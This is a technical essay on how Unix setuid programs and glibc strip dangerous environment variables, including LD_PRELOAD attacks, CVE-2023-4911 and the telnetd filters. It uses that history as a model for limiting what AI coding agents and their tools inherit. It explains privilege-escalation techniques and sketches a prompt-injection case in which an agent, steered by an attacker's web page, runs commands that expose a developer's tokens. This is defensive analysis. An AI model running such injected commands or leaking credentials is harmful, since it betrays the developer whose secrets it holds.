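# Unix setuid environment stripping as a model for limiting what AI agents inherit

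## How programs and agents inherit their surroundings

A setuid program on Unix runs with the privileges of its file's owner, often root, the administrator account, no matter who starts it. The person who starts it still supplies much of its surroundings, including its environment variables. These are named values, such as `HOME=/home/ana`, that a process receives when it starts and by default passes to the programs it starts. Some of them can make a program load code from outside the program, so on Linux the standard C library, glibc, removes a list of them before a setuid program begins.

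AI agents raise a similar problem. An agent is a language model plus the program that runs it in a loop and lets it use tools. People often launch one from a shell whose environment contains access tokens and search paths, in a folder whose files strangers may have written. Whether a rule like glibc's could limit what the agent picks up there depends on what Unix processes pass to each other and whether the attacker controls the process that passes it or the one that receives it.

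### Fork and exec

Unix starts a program in two steps. When a user types `git push` into a shell, the shell first calls fork, which duplicates the running process. According to the Linux manual page *fork(2)*, the child is a near-exact copy of its parent and gets copies of the parent's open file descriptors, the small numbers a process uses to refer to its open files and connections. The child then calls exec (`execve` on Linux), which replaces the shell's code and memory with Git's but keeps the same process and process ID.

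Exec takes three things from its caller: the path of the program, the command-line arguments, and an array of `name=value` strings that becomes the new program's environment. The caller usually passes along its own environment, and a forked child begins with a copy of its parent's, as Linux man-pages' *environ(7)* describes, so a variable set once in a login script usually reaches every program started from that login. But the demonstration program in Linux man-pages' *execve* passes an empty array, and a hostile caller can pass any strings it chooses. It can even list the same name twice with different values, so that a program checks the harmless first entry but uses the last, as *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO* (Wheeler, 2003) explains in the chapter *Environment Variables*.

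Besides its environment, a process inherits its working directory, from which it interprets any path that does not begin with a slash. Linux man-pages' *chdir(2)* confirms that fork copies the working directory and exec leaves it unchanged. Open files stay open across exec unless a program has marked them to close. The process also keeps its user identity, except when it executes a setuid program.

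### The setuid exception

Every process has a real user ID, which records who owns it, and an effective user ID, which the kernel uses to determine what the process may do (the Linux man page *credentials(7)* lists a few more). The two normally match. When a process executes a file whose setuid bit is set, exec changes the effective ID to the file owner's ID and leaves the real ID unchanged.

*How To Write a Setuid Program* (Bishop, 1987) explains the need for setuid with the example of a program that logs its own use. Users must be able to add to the log by running the program, but not to edit the log by hand. If the program and the log have the same owner and the setuid bit is on, the program can write to the log no matter who runs it, while users' other programs cannot. As a result, the process has the owner's powers but inherits its surroundings from the caller.

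Bishop showed how an attacker can use an inherited environment variable to run code as root. In his example, a setuid-root program runs a utility named `printfile` through `popen`, a library function that passes the command to a shell. The shell searches for `printfile` in the directories listed in the `PATH` variable, in order. The attacker puts a private directory at the front of `PATH`, writes a program named `printfile` there, and starts the setuid program. The shell finds the attacker's `printfile` first and runs it as root.

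Setting `PATH` to a safe value did not fix the problem. Shells of the time also took a variable called `IFS` from the environment, which lists the characters that separate words. With `IFS` set to the letter o, the command `show` became `sh w`, which runs the program `sh` instead. Shells such as bash have since stopped importing `IFS`, but the case shows how obscure a dangerous variable can be.

A program also inherits much more than variables. Wheeler's chapter *Other Inputs* adds the current directory, signals, resource limits and the umask, a setting that limits who may read and write newly created files. A checklist by the programmer Henry Spencer, preserved as NetBSD's *setuid(7)*, includes the case of a caller who closes standard output before starting the program. The next file the program opens may then get standard output's number, so the program's printed messages are written to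 that file. Spencer called the list "rather long... and probably incomplete," and parts of it are outdated, as its preface states.

### The dynamic loader

A careful programmer can deal with `PATH` in the first lines of a program, but `LD_PRELOAD` is worse because it acts before those lines run.

Most programs do not contain all the code they use. Common functions, such as the one that lists a directory, sit in shared libraries, which the dynamic loader finds and loads before the program runs. According to Linux man-pages' *ld.so(8)*, when a program names a library without a slash, the loader searches the directories recorded in the program file, then those in the variable `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`, then a system cache, and finally `/lib` and `/usr/lib`. Whoever controls `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` can therefore swap in a whole library.

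`LD_PRELOAD` is more direct because it names extra libraries to load ahead of all others. When two libraries define a function of the same name, the loader by default uses the first definition it finds. An attacker can write a small library containing a function called `readdir`, set `LD_PRELOAD=/tmp/evil.so`, and start a program that lists files. Each time the program calls `readdir`, the attacker's version runs inside the program's process, with access to its memory and privileges. A library can also carry start-up code, which the loader runs before the program's main function and so before the program can inspect its environment. The loader therefore has to do the cleaning, and glibc has a secure-execution mode for this, which it enters when a kernel flag called AT_SECURE is nonzero.

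Developers use `LD_PRELOAD` legitimately, for instance to debug a program without rebuilding it, but intruders use it too. MITRE ATT&CK's *Hijack Execution Flow* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers malware that replaces `readdir` and `execve` to hide its own files from commands like `ls`. It also lists Ebury, which infects SSH servers, the programs that accept remote logins, and uses the variable to get into whatever those login sessions launch. Because child processes inherit the variable, one setting reaches every descendant that keeps it. The loader's `--preload` command-line option does the same thing for a single program without affecting its child processes.

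A program does not have to be setuid to be attacked through its environment. Wheeler reprinted a June 2002 message to the Bugtraq security mailing list in which a contributor signing as ari described an administrator who wants to let people transfer files but not log in. Instead of a shell, their accounts get a small program, `nologin`, that records the attempt and exits. The SSH server, however, reads environment variables from a file in the user's home directory, `.ssh/environment`. A user uploads a library and a one-line file that sets `LD_PRELOAD`, then logs in and gets a shell, because the library takes over `nologin` before it can reject the login. Since `nologin` was not setuid, it started with matching real and effective user IDs, so the C library did not strip anything from its environment. Agents bring back this arrangement, in which a trusted service starts a program whose environment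 comes from a file that the wrong person can write.

### Denylists and allowlists

A filter on inherited variables can be a denylist, which removes the variables it names and passes the rest, or an allowlist, which passes only the variables it names. NIST, the US standards institute, gives "blacklist" as an older name for a denylist. An allowlist is also called default-deny, after the policy that NIST defines as denying all and allowing by exception.

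The mail server sendmail starts separate delivery programs to put messages into mailboxes. Before starting these programs, early releases of sendmail version 8 deleted `IFS` and every variable beginning with `LD_` from the environment. Since version 8.7, according to O'Reilly's *The Environment*, a chapter from a sendmail handbook, sendmail has built the environment from scratch. It sets `AGENT` and the time zone itself, copies two variables that some operating systems need, and passes nothing else by default.

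Wheeler argued for that change because there is "no practical method of listing" all the dangerous values. Many variables are undocumented, he wrote, and even a programmer who had read the source of every program involved could not know what someone would add next year. In an old edition of the manual for glibc, its C library, GNU likewise advised programmers writing setuid programs to decide which variables are safe and reject the rest. Yet glibc's own automatic stripping uses a denylist. Among the classic Unix tools, sudo, which runs commands as another user, is the one that denies by default.

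Omissions from an allowlist are also easier to notice than omissions from a denylist. If an allowlist lacks a name that a program needs, the program breaks and somebody complains. A denylist can lack a name that an attacker can use for years before anyone notices, because everything still works. This makes allowlists better for security, but they break enough programs to matter, which probably explains much of why denylists are still used.

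If either list matches only variable names, it leaves their values unchecked, so a filter that keeps `PATH` also keeps whatever directories the caller put in it. Wheeler's remedy was to erase the environment and then set `PATH` to a plain value such as `/bin:/usr/bin`.

### Launching an agent

When a developer opens a terminal, moves into a project directory and types the name of a coding agent, the shell forks and execs, as it did for Git. This starts the harness, an ordinary program that reads settings, starts tools and carries out the model's requests. The harness inherits the shell's exported variables, the project directory as its working directory, and the developer's user ID.

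The harness then reads its settings from the developer's home directory and sometimes from the project directory, which the developer may have just downloaded. Settings can name tools to start, including MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. The harness often starts these as child processes, with a fork and an exec for each.

The model commonly runs on a company's servers, not on the developer's machine. The harness sends it the conversation so far, and the model replies with text. When the reply contains a request to run a command, the harness starts a shell, runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole thing back. The harness inherits the environment and passes it to the child processes it starts, unless it prepares a smaller one for them. The model inherits nothing in the Unix sense, but it can still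 read the environment by requesting a command. If it requests `env`, which prints all variables, every token in the shell's environment ends up in the conversation.

In an ordinary launch of this kind, no process changes its user ID. AT_SECURE stays at zero, so glibc strips nothing from the environment, whatever it contains. Each process has the developer's full access to files and the network. This is an example of ambient authority, which is access a process has because of where it runs or which user it runs as, without anyone granting it for the task.

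### Integrity and confidentiality

Attackers can exploit this chain in two directions, and it is easy to mistake a defence against one for a defence against the other.

The integrity danger is that an attacker can use the environment to take control of a trusted program. Bishop's `printfile` attack and the `nologin` trick are both examples. In the agent version, a settings file in a stranger's repository sets a variable that changes how the harness, or a tool it starts, behaves.

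Confidentiality is at risk when an untrusted program can read secrets from a trusted environment. Bishop also described a case of this, in which a setuid program opens a sensitive file as descriptor 9 and then runs a program chosen by the user, which can read from that descriptor. With agents, the untrusted program might be an MCP server someone found online, or a command the model chose after reading a web page containing an attacker's instructions. Either can read the developer's tokens from the environment the harness passed along.

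Setuid stripping was built for the integrity danger. It protects the program being started from variables set by a less trusted caller. Those variables don't need to be hidden from the program, since the caller chose them. When a harness starts a tool, however, the harness holds the secrets and the tool is the less trusted program. A harness that stripped only a list of loader variables would remove `LD_PRELOAD` but still pass the cloud password to the tool.

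### A sample environment

The twelve variables below are a small test for any filtering rule. All of them, except perhaps `LD_PRELOAD`, could be set in one developer's shell on an ordinary working day.

| Variable | What it does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | Lists the directories in which shells and many other programs look for a command | Integrity: a hostile directory at the front supplies a false `git` |
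| `HOME` | Gives the user's login directory, where many programs look for personal settings | Integrity: a different directory supplies different settings |
| `TERM` | Names the type of terminal, so that programs can format their output | Little |
| `LANG` | Sets the default language and regional formats | Little |
| `LD_PRELOAD` | Names libraries that the dynamic loader loads before all others | Integrity: foreign code runs inside the process |
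| `PYTHONPATH` | Adds directories in which Python looks for modules, ahead of its standard library | Integrity: a file with the right name runs in place of the real module |
| `GIT_SSH_COMMAND` | Gives the command that Git runs in place of plain `ssh` to reach a remote repository | Integrity: the value is itself a command |
| `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` | Points to the socket of ssh-agent, a helper (unrelated to AI) that holds the user's login keys | Confidentiality: a process that reaches the socket can log in as the user |
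| `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` | Holds the secret half of a key pair for Amazon's cloud | Confidentiality |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Holds an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub | Confidentiality |
| `DATABASE_URL` | By convention, gives the address of an application's database, often with the password in it | Confidentiality; also integrity, if someone points it at another database |
| `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` | Sets the address to which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends its requests to the model | Integrity, with a loss of secrets as the result |

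Some of these variables are hard to classify. `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` usually holds no secret, and a program that merely reads it learns little. But an attacker who can set it can redirect the harness's requests, and may steal the developer's conversations and possibly the access key sent with them. `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` holds only the path to a socket. The keys never leave ssh-agent, but it signs login requests for any process that can open that socket.

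An allowlist of `PATH`, `HOME`, `TERM` and `LANG` would drop the other eight variables, including every credential in the table. It would also break `git push` for a developer whose only usable SSH key is in ssh-agent, because `ssh` could not find the socket. If someone adds `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` back so that the AI agent can push, every other command the AI agent runs with that environment can also log in as the developer.

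## The GNU C library's rule for setuid programs

The kernel gives each new process a number that determines whether glibc strips the process's environment. If the number is zero, glibc leaves every variable unchanged. Otherwise, glibc enters secure-execution mode, in which it ignores a fixed list of variables and deletes them before the program's own code runs.

### The AT_SECURE flag

When a program starts, the kernel places a table called the auxiliary vector in its memory, along with the arguments and the environment. The table holds information the loader needs, such as the processor type and the AT_SECURE flag. The caller chooses the environment, but the kernel writes this table, so a user cannot switch the flag off before starting a setuid program.

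Linux man-pages lists three reasons for a nonzero value. The usual one is that the process's real and effective user IDs, or its real and effective group IDs, differ. This happens when someone runs a setuid program or a setgid program, which takes on the privileges of its file's group.

The kernel also sets the flag when a program gains capabilities, the separate pieces into which Linux divides root's powers. An administrator can give a network tool the one capability it needs to send raw packets, without making it setuid. When an ordinary user runs the tool, its user IDs match, but the kernel still sets the flag because the process can do something its caller could not. Linux security modules such as SELinux, which enforce extra access rules, can also set the flag under their own policies.

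glibc reads the entry early in start-up and stores the answer in an internal variable, `__libc_enable_secure`. This arrangement dates from a change to glibc's *dl support* code in about 2003. Other parts of the library then check that variable and do not have to compare IDs themselves.

The kernel sets AT_SECURE anew at every exec. If a setuid-root program starts a second program without changing its IDs, the real and effective IDs still differ, so the second program also runs in secure-execution mode. But if the first program sets its real ID to root before the exec, the two IDs match, and the second program starts with AT_SECURE at zero, even though it has full root privileges and an environment that may have come from an ordinary user.

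### The list and the loop

In early October 2023 the list had 22 names, all in one small header file, `unsecvars.h`. The full list appears in glibc developer Adhemerval Zanella's commit *elf: Remove unsecvars* (2023), which deleted the file and the code that used it. The commit was an experiment on Zanella's own branch, with "TODO" for a description. The main version of glibc kept the list and added to it a few weeks later.

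| Purpose | Variables | What a hostile value could do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding code to load | `LD_PRELOAD`, `LD_AUDIT`, `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`, `LD_ORIGIN_PATH` | Make the loader load the attacker's library |
| Choosing between versions of a function | `LD_DYNAMIC_WEAK`, `LD_HWCAP_MASK` | Select a different version, perhaps one with a known bug |
| Debugging and profiling | `LD_DEBUG`, `LD_DEBUG_OUTPUT`, `LD_PROFILE`, `LD_SHOW_AUXV` | Print internal details, or write files with the program's privileges |
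| Text, language and time | `GCONV_PATH`, `LOCPATH`, `NLSPATH`, `TZDIR` | Supply false data files; `GCONV_PATH` can also bring in code, because glibc converts between character sets with loadable modules |
| Looking up names on a network | `HOSTALIASES`, `LOCALDOMAIN`, `NIS_PATH`, `RES_OPTIONS`, `RESOLV_HOST_CONF` | Send the program to the wrong machine, or make it open a file of the attacker's choice |
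| Other files and directories | `GETCONF_DIR`, `MALLOC_TRACE`, `TMPDIR` | Change where the program looks for files or writes them |

Twelve of the 22 names do not start with `LD_`, and several have no obvious connection with security. `TZDIR`, for instance, only specifies the directory for time-zone data. It is dangerous because a setuid program may be able to open files that its caller cannot.

The header packs the names of the variables to remove into one string, with a zero byte after each. In secure-execution mode, the loader calls `unsetenv` on the first name, skips past the next zero byte, and repeats until no names are left. `unsetenv` deletes every entry with a given name, so the old trick of listing a variable twice fails. Another copy of the loop serves statically linked programs, which contain all their library code and normally start without the dynamic loader.

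The loop matches exact names. Early versions of sendmail 8 deleted every variable that began with `LD_`, but glibc deletes only the `LD_` variables on its list. It handles a few others separately. `LD_PROFILE_OUTPUT`, which sets the directory for profiling data, is not among the 22 listed variables, but in secure-execution mode glibc ignores it and always uses `/var/profile`. `LD_TRACE_LOADED_OBJECTS` makes a program print the libraries it needs instead of running. If the loader is in a special mode like this while the secure flag is on, it exits.

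### The exception for LD_PRELOAD

The loader reads `LD_PRELOAD` before the loop deletes it, and even in secure-execution mode it can still load some of the libraries listed there. According to Linux man-pages, it skips any library name that contains a slash, searches only the standard system directories for the rest, and loads a library only if its file has the setuid bit set.

An attacker who sets `LD_PRELOAD=/tmp/evil.so` fails because the path contains slashes. The bare name `evil.so` works only if someone with root access has already put that file in a directory such as `/usr/lib` and marked it setuid. Few libraries are marked setuid, since nobody runs a library as a program, so here the mark serves as the administrator's approval. Since version 2.13, glibc has applied the same conditions to `LD_AUDIT`, which loads libraries that monitor the loader.

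glibc also makes an exception for `LD_DEBUG`, which it ignores in secure-execution mode unless `/etc/suid-debug` exists. The file's contents don't matter. An ordinary user cannot create files in `/etc`, so this permission also has to come from the administrator.

While adding an AT_SECURE check to musl, a smaller C library used by Alpine Linux, its author Rich Felker called glibc's handling of `LD_PRELOAD` "really misguided" (Felker, 2011, *Re: LD_PRELOAD and RTLD_NEXT support*). He wrote that it had very few valid uses and that nobody could predict which future kernel features would open a hole in the check. He thought a privileged program should ignore everything in its starting environment that the user controls. glibc's attempt to sort safe settings from unsafe ones inside a single variable, described below, supports his view better than the preload exception, which has a narrow and fairly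 clear condition.

### Removing and ignoring

If a setuid program never started another program, ignoring the dangerous variables would be enough. glibc provides `secure_getenv` for this. In glibc's source, the function is one line long. It returns `NULL` in secure-execution mode and otherwise looks up the variable as usual. The variable stays in the environment, where other code can still find it.

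Removing `LD_PRELOAD` from a setuid program's environment, rather than only ignoring it, protects the program's child processes. Suppose a user sets `LD_PRELOAD=/tmp/evil.so` and runs a setuid-root backup program. The loader does not load the library into the backup program, and glibc deletes the variable from the program's environment. The backup program then sets its real user ID to root and starts `tar` to pack some files. Because `tar`'s real and effective IDs match, the kernel leaves AT_SECURE at zero. If `LD_PRELOAD` were still in the environment, `tar`'s loader would load the attacker's library and run its code as root.

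This danger needs a program that both makes its IDs match and passes its environment on. Researchers at the security company Qualys wanted such a program for an attack on Linux, but reported in *Looney Tunables* (2023) that they knew of none. They did know of one on OpenBSD, another Unix system, where the setuid program `chpass` sets its user ID to root and runs `pwd_mkdb`. Attackers could exploit this through the flaw CVE-2019-19726. Removing the variables may therefore seldom stop an attack on an ordinary Linux system, but it has little downside and also protects setuid programs that an organisation has written for itself and no outside researcher has examined.

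glibc developers made a similar argument in 2023 about variables that tune memory allocation. Zanella Netto and Poyarekar (2023), in *elf: Add all malloc tunable to unsecvars*, pointed out that a setuid program might ignore such a variable while its non-setuid child read it and changed its behaviour. They were not sure that anyone could make practical use of this. Still, they thought that anyone who wanted the child to have those settings should start it through a small wrapper program that set them, and not use the setuid process "as the messenger."

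### Three treatments for tunables

A tunable is an adjustable setting inside glibc. Most tunables concern memory allocation, such as the size above which the allocator handles a memory request separately. Users can set several at once in the environment variable `GLIBC_TUNABLES`, separated by colons, as in `glibc.malloc.check=2:glibc.malloc.mmap_threshold=4096`. Some also have their own older variables, such as `MALLOC_CHECK_`, which turns on checks for memory errors.

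In January 2017 the patch glibc's *tunables: Fix environment variable processing for setuid binaries* sorted tunables by what should happen to them in secure-execution mode, following a suggestion from the developer Florian Weimer:

- **Erase** (`SXID_ERASE`): the setuid program does not read the tunable, and glibc deletes it so that child processes cannot read it either.
- **Ignore but pass on** (`SXID_IGNORE`): the setuid program does not read the tunable, but a child process outside secure-execution mode can.
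- **Always read** (`NONE`): the setuid program uses the tunable as any other program would.

Erasing was the default, and the patch applied it to `MALLOC_CHECK_` because glibc had until then wrongly passed that variable to child processes. The patch assigned the other memory-allocation tunables of the time to "ignore but pass on," since programs already relied on that behaviour. Developers had discussed abolishing that option but left the change for a later release.

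With these treatments, glibc could no longer just keep or delete `GLIBC_TUNABLES`. It had to read the value, pick out the settings to keep, and write a new value. In the example above, the new value would be `glibc.malloc.mmap_threshold=4096`, without the `check` setting. glibc had to do this at the start of a setuid program, with root's privileges, on a string that the attacker had written.

### The flaw in the filter

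The rewriting code contained a serious flaw, CVE-2023-4911, which Qualys disclosed on 3 October 2023. An April 2021 commit to repair the filter, titled "Fix SXID_ERASE behavior in setuid programs," had introduced the flaw in glibc 2.34.

For each `GLIBC_TUNABLES` entry, the loader made a copy of the string and wrote the permitted settings into the copy. It assumed that the filtered text could never be longer than the original. The assumption fails for a malformed value such as `name=name=val`, where `name` stands for a tunable that glibc should pass on:

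1. The parser reads up to the first equals sign and takes the rest, `name=val`, as the value. It writes the whole string, `name=name=val`, into the copy, which is now full.
2. There is no colon, so the parser has reached the end and should stop. Instead it stays at the start of the value and goes round the loop again.
3. It now reads `name=val` as a second tunable and adds it after a colon, past the end of the copy.

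The result is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the memory set aside for a piece of data and overwrites what lies next to it. Qualys used the overflow to gain full root privileges on default installations of Fedora 37 and 38, Ubuntu 22.04 and 23.04, and Debian 12 and 13. Alpine Linux was not affected because it uses the musl C library instead of the GNU one.

Qualys found the bug by reading the code, then tried two fuzzers, programs that search for crashes by feeding in large numbers of altered inputs. Given a list of tunable names, both fuzzers found the overflow again in less than a second. Although the bug was not hard to find once someone looked, it had been in glibc for almost two and a half years, in code meant to make setuid programs safer.

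The simpler deletion loop still worked. Qualys considered using the overflow to write `LD_PRELOAD` back into the environment, but dismissed the idea because the loader cleans `GLIBC_TUNABLES` before it deletes the listed variables, so it would have removed the new `LD_PRELOAD` too. Qualys had to attack the loader's own memory instead.

The immediate fix made the parser stop at the end of the string. In a reply to the announcement, the security researcher known as Solar Designer (2023) pointed to a broader remedy used by the distribution ALT Linux, which had completely disabled tunables for setuid and setgid programs.

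glibc's developers soon did the same. In November 2023, Zanella Netto and Poyarekar (2023), in *elf: Ignore GLIBC_TUNABLES for setuid/setgid binaries*, removed the three treatments and the code that rewrote the string. In secure-execution mode, the function that reads tunables now returns at once. The two developers described the old levels as a retrofit, meant to preserve how the memory-allocation variables had behaved before tunables existed. CVE-2023-4911 had shown how hard it was to parse them safely. Even a perfect parser would have left users able to change how a setuid program behaved, and someone would have had to judge whether each new tunable was safe for that.

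The developers acknowledged that users could no longer use environment tunables to turn on certain protections for setuid programs, such as memory tagging on ARM processors, which helps catch memory errors. An administrator would instead need a wrapper script or, some day, a system-wide setting.

That setting arrived in July 2026 with glibc 2.44 (release notes forwarded by Coopersmith, 2026, *The GNU C Library version 2.44 is now available, fixes 3 CVEs*). Administrators can now write tunables in `/etc/tunables.conf`, and `ldconfig` stores them in the cache that the loader reads at start-up. By default, these tunables do not apply to programs in secure-execution mode (Linux man-pages, 2026, *tunables.conf(5)*). To include those programs, the administrator has to add a keyword such as `onlysecure` or `anysecure` to a line.

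glibc's *System-wide Tunables*, a page of its manual, warns that settings applied this way get no safety screening, so only the administrator should be able to write to the file. glibc has stopped trying to judge which of the user's settings are harmless. For setuid programs it takes tunables only from someone who already controls the machine.

### How the list has changed

A denylist can lack a name it needs for years. `LD_HWCAP_MASK`, which hides processor features from the loader, had existed since glibc 2.1 was released in 1999, but a developer did not write the change that added it to the list until March 2017. glibc often contains several versions of the same function for different processors. Poyarekar (2017), in *LD_HWCAP_MASK read in setuid binaries*, reasoned that a user could make a setuid program choose an outdated version and exploit any bug in it, even on a newer machine that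 would normally never run that version. The change was a precaution, as there was no known attack.

`GLIBC_TUNABLES` has gone on and off the list. In February 2017, Poyarekar (2017), in *Drop GLIBC_TUNABLES for setxid programs when tunables is disabled*, dealt with copies of glibc built without support for tunables. Such a copy would pass the variable along unchanged to a child process, which might use another copy of glibc that did support tunables. The patch deleted the variable in builds that could not clean it, and the *unsecvars.h* that Debian shipped with glibc 2.28 includes a condition that does this. That header also listed `LD_USE_LOAD_BIAS`, which glibc later stopped supporting and dropped from the list.

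By version 2.38, the list included `GLIBC_TUNABLES` in all builds. On the day Qualys disclosed the overflow, *Propagate GLIBC_TUNABLES in setxid binaries* (Poyarekar, 2023) removed it because some tunables were still supposed to reach child processes. Solar Designer remarked that this change was not part of the security fix and exposed the risky code somewhat more. The 22-name header dates from the following day. On 21 November, *elf: Add GLIBC_TUNABLES to unsecvars* (Zanella, 2023) restored the name to the list in the main version of glibc. Setuid programs now ignore all tunables, so a setuid program must itself set any tunable meant for its children.

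A later patch in the same series added seven memory-allocation variables, such as `MALLOC_ARENA_MAX` and `MALLOC_PERTURB_`. That brought the list to 30 names, with fifteen patches still to come. The loader's manual page still lists the 22 older names, one of them twice, and describes them only as variables that the affected set "include[s]". A programmer who copies the list from there will get an incomplete one.

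Zanella Netto and Poyarekar also rewrote the automatic test for the list. The test sets variables, starts a setgid copy of itself, and checks that the listed ones are gone. It also checks that the unlisted variables `LD_BIND_NOW`, `LD_BIND_NOT` and the obsolete `LD_ASSUME_KERNEL` arrive unchanged. So at that point glibc's developers considered it correct for unlisted variables to pass through, including some that the loader itself reads.

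*The GNU C Library security advisories update for 2025-05-16* (O'Donell, 2025) announced CVE-2025-4802, which affects statically linked setuid programs. Such a program contains its own copy of glibc, but it may still load a library while running, for instance when it looks up a network address. Affected versions of glibc could search for that library in directories the user had put in `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`. That variable was on glibc's list of variables to remove, but the start-up code for static programs used its value anyway, so a complete list would not have prevented the flaw.

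Solar Designer (2025) confirmed the flaw with a small static program and a fake library that printed "intercepted." He gave the program the setgid bit and set `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` to his own directory, and the fake library still ran. According to him, glibc's developers had traced the flaw to a 2017 commit and the fix to a 2023 commit, so new versions no longer had the flaw when the advisory appeared. Updating glibc does not fix existing static programs, because each contains a copy of the old code. The practical risk seems small, since O'Donell knew of no setuid program with the problem, though he could not rule out custom ones.

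Version 2.44 fixed three more catalogued flaws, none involving environment variables. Two were in how the library handles DNS replies, and the third was a crash in character conversion.

### Felker's objection

Felker had argued years before the tunables flaw that glibc should ignore dangerous variables rather than delete them. He did so in *environment cleaning of unsecvars by setuid/gid programs not documented*, a bug report opened in 2007 because GNU's manual did not mention the deletions. The manual still did not mention them five years later, when the discussion between Jaeger and Felker (2012) turned to whether glibc should delete any variables at all.

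Part of his complaint was that programs may have good uses for these variables. A setuid program might inspect one to determine whether it is safe. It might also give up its privileges before starting another program for the user, in which case the variables can do no more harm than if the user had started that program directly. To keep glibc from deleting `LD_DEBUG`, another participant, Paul Pluzhnikov, had written a wrapper entirely in assembly language that changed its user ID and then started another program.

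Felker's more serious argument was about security. He wrote that a program that keeps its privileges and starts other programs must clear the whole environment, or all but a small allowlist of variables. Programmers who see glibc deleting dangerous variables may forget this step or assume they don't need it. But glibc "only knows about the variables which it uses," and a variable used by another library or application can be just as dangerous.

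He was right about what the list covers. It contains no variables for Python, Git or any other program outside glibc, so other libraries need their own protection. The encryption library OpenSSL, for example, reads its own variables through a function in OpenSSL (2018) that calls `secure_getenv` where it is available. In a setuid process, this makes OpenSSL ignore the variables but leaves them in the environment, and a child process whose real and effective IDs match will use them.

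It is less clear that removing the variables makes programmers careless. Felker named no program whose author had skipped cleaning the environment because of glibc, and forgetful programmers have more to clean if the variables are left in place. If they forget, a root child process may inherit `PYTHONPATH` on a system with glibc, and `LD_PRELOAD` as well on a system with musl.

The Linux distribution NixOS starts its privileged programs through small wrappers built with musl. According to comments in the wrapper's source, musl does not drop variables in secure mode. Without further steps, a user could set `LD_PRELOAD`, have the wrapper pass it to the real program, and gain privileges. The wrapper therefore includes a copy of glibc's `unsecvars.h` and deletes the variables itself.

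The NixOS developers also wanted to protect programs that receive only capabilities from the wrapper. These programs do not run in secure-execution mode, so glibc would not clean their environments. The wrapper also deletes eight memory-allocation variables that were not in glibc's header at the time. Glibc added seven of them to the header in November 2023.

On balance, removal seems worthwhile. It protects child processes against the variables that glibc's developers understand best, even when the programmer has forgotten about them. But it does not replace the allowlist that Felker called for, which the GNU manual also recommended for setuid programs. Some programs need an allowlist because they have root's privileges but AT_SECURE is not set, so glibc removes nothing for them.

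### The sample environment

If a user starts a setuid-root program with the twelve variables from the sample environment, glibc deletes `LD_PRELOAD` and leaves the other eleven. The result is the same with the 22-name list and the 30-name list.

glibc keeps `PATH`, although its own functions use it to find programs, so it does not stop Bishop's `printfile` attack. It also keeps `PYTHONPATH` and `GIT_SSH_COMMAND`. If a setuid program runs a Python script or `git fetch` as root without cleaning its environment, the user can supply a module or command that will run as root. glibc keeps `LANG` too, but this is less dangerous because it removes `LOCPATH`. The user can still choose a language but cannot make glibc read the language files from a private directory.

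glibc also leaves in place the four variables that hold credentials or give access to them (`SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, `GITHUB_TOKEN` and `DATABASE_URL`), because its rule protects the program being started and does not hide secrets from it.

Since version 2.40, glibc has had a tunable, `glibc.rtld.enable_secure`, that makes an ordinary program such as an MCP server run as if it were setuid. According to glibc's *News*, the tunable is for testing and is "not meant to be a security feature." Even if it worked perfectly, the server would still receive eleven of the twelve variables, including every credential.

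## Programs that must clean the environment themselves: sudo and telnetd

When a root process starts another root program, AT_SECURE stays at zero and glibc removes nothing. This is fine if the administrator set the whole environment. But if the parent process copied in values from someone less trusted, it must remove the dangerous ones itself, because neither the kernel nor glibc records where a value came from.

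Two old Unix programs, telnetd and sudo, must clean the environment themselves. The telnet server, telnetd, starts a root program with variables from a person who has not yet logged in, and sudo starts one with variables from an ordinary user. The GNU version of telnetd relied on a short denylist for about thirty years and dropped it after three flaws in early 2026. sudo changed to an allowlist in 2007.

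### A stranger's variables in a root process

Telnet is a remote-login protocol that SSH has mostly replaced. When someone connects, a service called inetd starts telnetd as root. telnetd then starts `login`, also as root, to ask for a name and password. The protocol lets the client send environment variables, such as the terminal type. telnetd stored these in its own environment, so `login` inherited them before checking the user's password.

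In October 1995, Hartman (1995), a developer of MIT's Kerberos login system, explained in *Telnet vulnerability* that a client could send `LD_PRELOAD` or `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` and make `login` load a false C library as root. The attacker first had to get the library onto the machine, for example through an ordinary account or a public upload directory. CERT (1995), a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, published an advisory the next day, and the flaw was later listed in the public catalogue as CVE-1999-0073.

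On many systems `login` was setuid root, but this did not protect it, because loaders of the time compared the real and effective user IDs, and under telnetd both were already root. Hartman's stopgap was to trigger the loader's protection deliberately by making `login` setgid to a new group. The real and effective group IDs would then differ, and most loaders would ignore the variables. This workaround failed on SGI's Irix, and Hartman recommended it only until a patch arrived.

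### Four patterns for thirty years

David Borman, whose telnet code many vendors used, fixed the flaw twice. His patch of 19 October 1995 had a bug that blocked every variable from the client. His patch of 23 October let them through again, except for `LIBPATH`, `IFS` and any variable whose name began with `LD_` or `_RLD_`. (`LIBPATH` and the `_RLD_` variables control the loader on some commercial Unix systems.)

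Hartman had seen several fixes that looked correct but were not. telnetd set variables in two places in its code, and some patches covered only one. Others removed only one copy of a variable that appeared twice. A filter that compared whole names could miss a name containing an equals sign. A list of variables to remove might also be incomplete, and Hartman reported that "several people" had suggested letting only certain variables through. He objected that a general allowlist would block variables useful to clients unless each vendor adapted it to its own system.

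Some developers accepted that drawback. *Telnetd Vulnerability Report* (Solar Designer, 2026) examines the telnetd that Rocky Linux 9 took from the NetKit package, whose last logged changes date from July 2000. This telnetd accepts only five environment variable names from the client. NetKit's older denylist is still in the source code, disabled, under the comment "insecure version." When Solar Designer adapted OpenBSD's telnetd for his own Linux distribution in 2001, he used NetKit's five names and refused any value that contained a slash or was 256 characters or longer. He also kept a denylist, but only to log likely attacks, which seems a better use for one.

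GNU InetUtils, the collection of network programs that provides telnetd for Debian and related distributions, kept Borman's four patterns. In early 2026, the function that applied them was still nearly identical to the October 1995 version.

A filter can also stop working without anyone editing it. In 2009 FreeBSD announced that changes to its environment-handling code had disabled telnetd's cleaning. Solar Designer recalled that even `LD_PRELOAD` got through. An allowlist applied by the same code would have failed just as completely, so maintainers of either kind of filter need a test that sends a forbidden variable and checks that it is removed.

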